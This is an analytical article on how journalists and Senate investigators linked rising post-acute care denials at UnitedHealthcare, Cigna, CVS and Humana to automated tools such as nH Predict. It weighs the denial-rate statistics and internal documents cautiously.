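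The plaintiffs in the Minnesota lawsuit against UnitedHealth cannot replay old cases because the court did not require the company to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. They must instead search policy documents, training materials and staff incentives for a change. UnitedHealth asked for more time to produce its documents, saying that records going back nearly nine years were difficult to collect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

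## How investigators linked insurers' denials to automation

The journalists and Senate staff who investigated automated denials in US health insurance worked from denial counts, internal documents and accounts from people inside the companies, because they could not rerun the software themselves. The counts show how much denial rates rose, and the documents show what managers knew and planned. The evidence that software changed reviewers' decisions comes mostly from employees who spoke to reporters.

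### What reporters found in 2023

In March 2023 the health news site STAT published *Denied by AI*, the first of several articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman on naviHealth and nH Predict. They reported that naviHealth used nH Predict's estimates to set the length of patients' stays and sometimes to decide whether to admit them. In November they reported that UnitedHealth had pressed its staff to follow the estimates, with a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. One percent of a predicted 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target can only have made sense as an average over many patients.

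UnitedHealth replied that the program was a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. But a manager can enforce a target even if the program never formally makes a decision. If staff met the target case by case, the company's records should show payment end dates clustered on the predicted day.

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published one case in which a denial closely matched a projected length of care. A patient entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019, and a naviHealth document gave a projection of 16.6 days of care based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. But if end dates were spread evenly over 20 days, one patient in 20 would match the prediction by chance, and a case that a lawyer brings to a Senate hearing is not randomly selected. The case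 also predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, so it does little to explain why UnitedHealthcare's denials rose later.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found a more telling statistic at another insurer, Cigna. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one the company accepted as a reason for the procedure. Company doctors could then reject the mismatches in batches. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

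Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were not examining most of these claims individually. Showing this requires no comparison with an earlier period or adjustment for case mix. The figure does not show whether the denials were wrong, since a claim can fail a valid rule that takes no time to apply. It also does not show when the practice began, because it is a single two-month average. An auditor with time stamps for several years could find out, because a fall in review time from minutes to seconds would reveal a new way of deciding even if the denial rate stayed level.

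Cigna answered that PxDx was simple code matching and did not use artificial intelligence. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Neither point conflicts with the average review time of 1.2 seconds, but the second distinguishes the case from prior authorization, where a denial can prevent treatment.

### What UnitedHealthcare's committees knew

The Senate inquiry began in May 2023, two months after STAT's first article. The Subcommittee's majority staff, who worked for its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a report of the results in October 2024. They had obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, along with denial counts that the companies did not have to give regulators.

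Minutes from the spring of 2021 come closest to recording an experiment. In March, a UnitedHealthcare committee that decides which services need prior authorization heard about the company's model for approving requests automatically, the "HCE Auto Authorization Model". The model selected requests to leave to staff by taking into account how often the company already denied a service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much money an automatic approval would save in staff time. Such a rule can push high denial rates higher if it sends requests for those services to staff more often and staff find more to deny.

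On April 16 the committee learned that testing had produced faster reviews and more denials. In May its members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage division. They tentatively approved the model anyway and agreed to consider later whether some requests the model decided automatically should go to staff instead.

The company's explanation for the extra denials, that reviewers had originally missed evidence against approval, is plausible. Software that brings up the relevant page of a long file could make a reviewer faster and more accurate, but it could also make her too ready to deny if it brings up the page that counts against the patient. The parts of the minutes that the Subcommittee quotes include neither the size of the increase nor the number of test cases. The Subcommittee also notes that clinicians using the technology made the additional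 denials, and does not show that the company used this model on requests for post-acute care.

At the April meeting the committee also approved a second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which pointed clinicians to evidence in a file and saved six to ten minutes per request. According to the minutes, the tool is "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". When members asked about possible bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. Neither tool is nH Predict, so a finding about one of the three does not apply to the others.

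### The move to naviHealth

The committee first heard about the authorization model in March 2021. According to another UnitedHealthcare committee's agenda from that month, post-acute care for Medicare Advantage members was moving to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum had bought in May 2020. The table shows these dates alongside UnitedHealthcare's denial rates.

| Year | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care | Documented events |
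|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | Optum buys naviHealth (May) |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | Committee considers the two tools; agenda announces the move to naviHealth (March to May) |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | First full year of naviHealth's management |

The Subcommittee writes that denials for skilled nursing accelerated once naviHealth took over. The denial rate did rise by more percentage points each year, by 2.7 in 2020, 3.2 in 2021 and 5.3 in 2022. But the largest proportional increase came in 2020, before the committee had considered either tool and before the move to naviHealth. The rate almost tripled that year, then grew by about three-quarters in each of the next two. Something was therefore already raising nursing denials before these changes, and it may have continued to do so afterward.

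The other two facility types fit the dates better, since their rates did not rise until 2021. But UnitedHealth has since sworn in the Minnesota lawsuit that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type. If that was also true in 2021 and 2022, nH Predict cannot have caused those increases, though naviHealth's staff, guidelines or instructions still could have.

The most direct written evidence linking nH Predict to admissions is a January 2022 presentation. It diagrams a hypothetical patient's path through the system. According to the notes below the diagram, a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the program decided admissions. Nobody has established who wrote the notes or for whom.

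Both accounts can be true if the program's estimate influenced the coordinator's recommendation but wasn't given as the reason for a decision. The rates in the Senate table cover admissions, while STAT's reporting on targets and the case of the patient from 2019 concern the end of a stay. If nH Predict mainly shortened stays, its effect would hardly appear in the table.

Other naviHealth documents could also have innocent explanations. In April 2022, the company told staff who took requests by phone not to "guide providers or give providers answers to the questions". That instruction may have been meant to increase denials or to get honest answers.

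In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials likely to be appealed. An email after its next meeting, in January, mentioned "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for post-acute care. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, but the Subcommittee suspected that the company wanted to correct only the denials that patients were likely to fight. The documents do not show that anyone built the model. If the company had used one that way, its overturn rate would probably have fallen while wrongful denials of patients who seldom appeal continued.

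### CVS and the cost of a "mistake"

CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, left the clearest record of how an insurer set the threshold for letting software approve requests. In 2019, CVS developed a model to predict how likely staff were to approve an inpatient stay. The company trained the model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on nearly half a million later requests from Medicare Advantage members.

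CVS tried two settings for a model that approved requests automatically. Under the first, the model approved a request only where the saving in staff time outweighed the expected cost of paying for care that staff would have refused. Under the second, it kept approving requests until the saving and the cost were about equal. CVS called it a "mistake" when the model approved a request that CVS staff thought they should deny.

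| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Estimated net result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | Gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize automatic approvals | 2.1% | Loss of more than $400,000 |

The 0.6-percentage-point difference amounts to roughly 3,000 more approvals, and CVS put the additional medical costs at over $8 million. Even under the stricter setting, the mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute admissions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation included a proposal to automatically approve 12.2% of Medicare Advantage inpatient requests but only 2.0% of those for post-acute care.

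The logic of the first setting fits in one line. If d is the chance that staff would deny a request, M the cost of the care and s the cost of having staff review it, automatic approval pays when

d × M < s

In an October 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient care across all its lines of business had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. It also estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 requests would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. At those averages, automatic approval saves money only if the chance that a reviewer would deny the request is below 0.7% (76 / 11,100). For care costing $1,000, the limit would be 7.6%. An insurer that follows this rule will send expensive care to human reviewers far more often than cheap care with the same medical justification, even though its software never denies anything.

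Calling an automatic approval a "mistake" also assumes that CVS's staff would have been right to deny it. CVS measured the model against its staff's judgment rather than Medicare's coverage rules. If staff had been refusing care that patients were entitled to, a correct automatic approval would have counted as a mistake.

CVS told the Subcommittee that it used these models only for analysis from 2019 to 2022, so none of this explains its denial rates in those years. It began using the admissions model in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing. CVS also said it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. Reviewers could see the output of its predictive tools on a case, but the company said it had not directed them to read that output or base decisions on it.

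Other documents show that in January 2019 CVS expected authorization requests for procedures in its Medicare Advantage division to grow by 16% that year, while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. That means 28% more requests per person, though automatic approvals could have absorbed the increase. According to a March 2022 agenda, the company had shelved a plan to reduce the number of prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The agenda is better evidence of motive than any denial rate, and it suggests one reason CVS kept reviewing so many requests.

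CVS's most openly cost-driven use of artificial intelligence barely showed in its denial rate. In April 2021, on the day a CVS vice president asked colleagues to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for the next year, they proposed Post-Acute Analytics, a vendor's system for monitoring patients in nursing facilities. CVS started with its plans in Ohio and Kentucky, had approved the system for 16 states by late 2022, and ended it in 2023. It first forecast three-year savings of $10 million to $15 million, then raised the forecast to $77.3 million. Its denial rate for nursing admissions was 18.8% in 2019, 18.0% in 2021 and 19.7% in 2022. The system dealt with patients who had already been admitted, so any savings would have come from shorter stays.

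### Humana's training sessions

The Subcommittee found no documents that tied automation to Humana's rising denials of long-term acute care. It pointed instead to training.

Humana held regular meetings at which reviewers voted on a sample case. At two 2020 sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, each with seven voters, six favored denial in May and the vote was four to three in June. In November and December 2021, 128 and 125 reviewers took part, and the right answer was denial both times. Slides described the hospitals as a "high cost intervention" and included advice on how to question a patient's doctors. They also included instructions not to approve such a stay merely because no nursing facility would take the patient, since the patient could stay in the ordinary hospital until a place opened. The sessions applied widely used medical guidelines, and other Humana training included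 cases that reviewers were supposed to approve.

Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 49.5% in 2021 and 61.4% in 2022. The large sessions took place in the last weeks of 2021, too late to have had much effect on that year's rate. They can therefore account for at most the 11.9 points added in 2022, a little over half of the total increase.

Even that is doubtful, because the rate also rose that year at competitors without Humana's training, by 14.5 points at UnitedHealthcare and by 7.0 at CVS. The training could explain about 5 points of Humana's increase if its rate would otherwise have risen as much as CVS's, and none if it would have risen as much as UnitedHealthcare's. CVS is the better comparison because UnitedHealthcare was changing its own procedures at the time, but one company is a weak basis for a precise estimate.

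The 2021 sessions could have supplied much better evidence, because reviewers voted on the same case before and after the presentation. Any shift toward denial would have measured the immediate effect of the training. The Senate report gives the number of people who voted in these polls but not how they voted.

Humana had also revised its letter templates in late 2019. A lead medical director wrote that the changes were "important for denial purposes" and helped the company "uphold a denial on appeal". According to the Subcommittee, the new wording was generally clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately. By mid-2022 reviewers had objected to letters that suggested hospice care as an alternative, and the company made that passage optional. In a training script from March 2023, Humana still told new physician reviewers that "a vast majority" of requests for these hospitals would not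 meet the criteria. That may have been true, but telling reviewers this before they open a file could make them more willing to deny the request.

The evidence does not rule out automation at Humana. The company had worked with naviHealth since 2017, under a contract that covered nH Predict's predecessor, LiveSafe. Humana's policies used the term "augmented intelligence" and left decisions to clinicians, but a passage on contractors referred to "Artificial Intelligence". The Subcommittee suggested that contractors may have had more freedom to leave people out of decisions, though the difference in wording is weak evidence for this.

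### Whether automation explains the rise

Of the three companies, only UnitedHealthcare had a large increase in denials that coincided with documented automation in the same process. In the Senate table, CVS's overall denial rate for post-acute care rose by less than two points, and Humana's nursing denials fell slightly between 2019 and 2022, while naviHealth was working for the company. Those figures do not support what Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, later reported, which was that the Senate report had found the companies' denial rates "skyrocketed" after they began using algorithmic tools.

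Humana's experience is weak evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that using naviHealth's software is enough to raise denials. The evidence is weak because naviHealth managed only some of Humana's post-acute care and any effect could have come before 2019. A company's instructions to its contractor may matter more than the software the contractor runs.

The documents show that UnitedHealthcare managers knew one tool had raised denials in testing and went ahead with it, and that the company handed post-acute care to a contractor whose own materials described a program guiding placements. The counts show that denials rose far more than changes between facility types can explain. No document links this rise to automation by showing that reviewers denied particular requests because of a model's output. The Subcommittee relies on STAT's reporting for its account of pressure on staff,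 so its report does not independently confirm that pressure. The Subcommittee notes that informal pressure is unlikely to appear "in computer code or official communication".

The Subcommittee acknowledged this limit. It said the figures were troubling whether technology or human discretion had caused them, and that it was still investigating the technology.

The companies' staggered rollouts could help answer much of the question. NaviHealth introduced a system for managing home health care for UnitedHealthcare in Georgia before other states, and CVS introduced Post-Acute Analytics a few states at a time. With monthly records, an analyst could check whether visits or stays became shorter in each state when its system started, compared with states that did not have it yet. At UnitedHealthcare, about 15% of the requests naviHealth handled still arrived through the insurer's older website in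 early 2023. Comparing those requests with the rest would be less reliable, because the doctors who used each route may have had different patients.

### What the Subcommittee recommended

The Subcommittee did not say how large a yearly increase should trigger the audits it proposed for individual types of service. Its figures show that the choice of category matters as much as the size of the increase. If a relative increase of more than 60% in a year triggered an audit, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing would have triggered one in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but its rate for all post-acute care combined never would have, because the largest annual increase in that rate was 50%.

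CMS had already planned audits for 2024 covering insurers that serve about 88% of enrollees. The Subcommittee doubted that the audits would catch many wrongful denials of post-acute care, because the criteria leave so much room for judgment about questions such as whether an illness is "complex enough".

In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they could use artificial intelligence to help predict the length of a stay, as long as they based each decision on the patient's own circumstances. CMS did not explain how a reviewer who has seen the prediction should keep it from affecting her judgment. The Subcommittee also recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools and that their internal committees write rules to protect reviewers from being unduly influenced by them.

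### Denial rates in June 2024

The inspector general's data from June 2024, which also supplied the appeal figures, allow a comparison of denial rates between insurers. Fierce Healthcare reported the figures for the two more expensive types of facility:

| Insurer | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS (Aetna) | 51% | 80% |
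| Average of the other 16 insurers | 41% | 42% |

UnitedHealth denied 12.9% of 41,486 requests for skilled nursing and Humana denied 13.5% of 26,450, according to Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a reprint of an article from the medical news site MedPage Today. The average for all 19 insurers was 12%. Molina had the highest rate, 23%, but received only 591 requests.

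These rates may not be comparable with those for 2022, because the volumes suggest that the two sources did not count the same requests. Humana's 2022 total in the Senate table works out at about 5,500 nursing requests a month, and its June 2024 figure is nearly five times as high. UnitedHealthcare's June 2024 figure is 1.8 times its monthly average for 2022. A direct comparison would show Humana's nursing denial rate more than doubling from 6.3% and UnitedHealthcare's staying near 12.6%.

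One possible reason is that the inspector general counted requests handled by contractors, while Humana's figures for the Senate may have left some of them out. If Humana itself still received 5,500 requests a month and denied 6.3% of them, contractors would have had to deny about 15% of the remaining 21,000 to produce the overall 13.5%. That 15% is close to naviHealth's 14% across all its clients. The apparent doubling could therefore come entirely from counting different requests, even if nobody's decisions changed. Comparing only percentages for the other two facility types would have the same weakness.

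Even if the counts matched, other differences would remain. June may not represent a full year, and new CMS rules that took effect in January 2024 restricted when insurers could apply their own coverage criteria. Humana's finance chief told investors that month to expect more approvals of inpatient care.

Comparing insurers within June 2024 is safer because they all answered the same data request, but the comparison still does not adjust for differences between their patients. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of nursing requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% for everyone else. Given the overall rate, residents must have accounted for only about one request in 20. Even doubling their number would add just 1.5 percentage points to an insurer's denial rate, too little to explain a change like UnitedHealthcare's between 2019 and 2022.

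Healthcare Dive reports that naviHealth also handled more than a third of requests for the two more expensive types of facility and denied them at higher rates than other contractors or insurers did. The higher rates fit the suspicion that moving work to naviHealth raises denials, but they could also arise if insurers give naviHealth harder cases. The investigators said their data could not show which denials were inappropriate.

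### The senators' letters and the insurers' replies

Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, wrote to the three companies after the inspector general's reports appeared. In their letter to Humana, which Blumenthal's office published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, the senators argue that little has changed since the Senate report and that the new figures cast doubt on Humana's later claims to have curbed prior authorization.

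The letter places the inspector general's data about a year and a half after the Senate report, but that interval runs from the end of the period the report covered. The data are from June 2024, four months before the report, so they cannot test any promise that Humana made after October 2024.

The letter also says that Humana denied 72% of rehabilitation requests, compared with an average of 41% at smaller insurers. According to Fierce Healthcare, 72% was Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care and its rate for rehabilitation was 54%, which makes the gap 13 percentage points, not 31. The letter repeats the claim that nursing denials more than doubled, without addressing the difference in volume.

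The letter's questions are more useful than its statistics. The senators asked for answers by July 28, 2026, covering the period since January 2023. They asked for yearly counts of requests, denials, appeals and reversals for each type of facility, which could connect the 2022 figures to those for 2024 if Humana counted them consistently. For patients already in nursing facilities, they asked how many received notice that coverage would end, after how many days on average, and how many received another notice after winning an appeal. These figures would cover the stage at which nH Predict is most likely to matter. The senators also asked Humana to name every predictive technology it uses and explain how it uses each. They did not ask for a model's output alongside the decision in each case, which would be needed to tell whether reviewers follow the model.

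Insurance groups objected to the inspector general's reports. AHIP said the reports ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of post-acute care. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, said the data were old and insurers had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. Even if that is true, it may not help patients who need nursing care after leaving the hospital. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees were in plans that required authorization for a nursing facility, according to KFF. The initial denials in the inspector general's study delayed care by an average of five to six days.

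HHS OIG recommended that CMS collect individual requests and investigate the variation between insurers. It lists these recommendations as open and not implemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026. Meanwhile, it has begun the next project in the series, which will estimate how often insurers refused post-acute care that met Medicare's rules, something its denial rates could not show. Reviewers will read the medical records for a sample of cases, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024).
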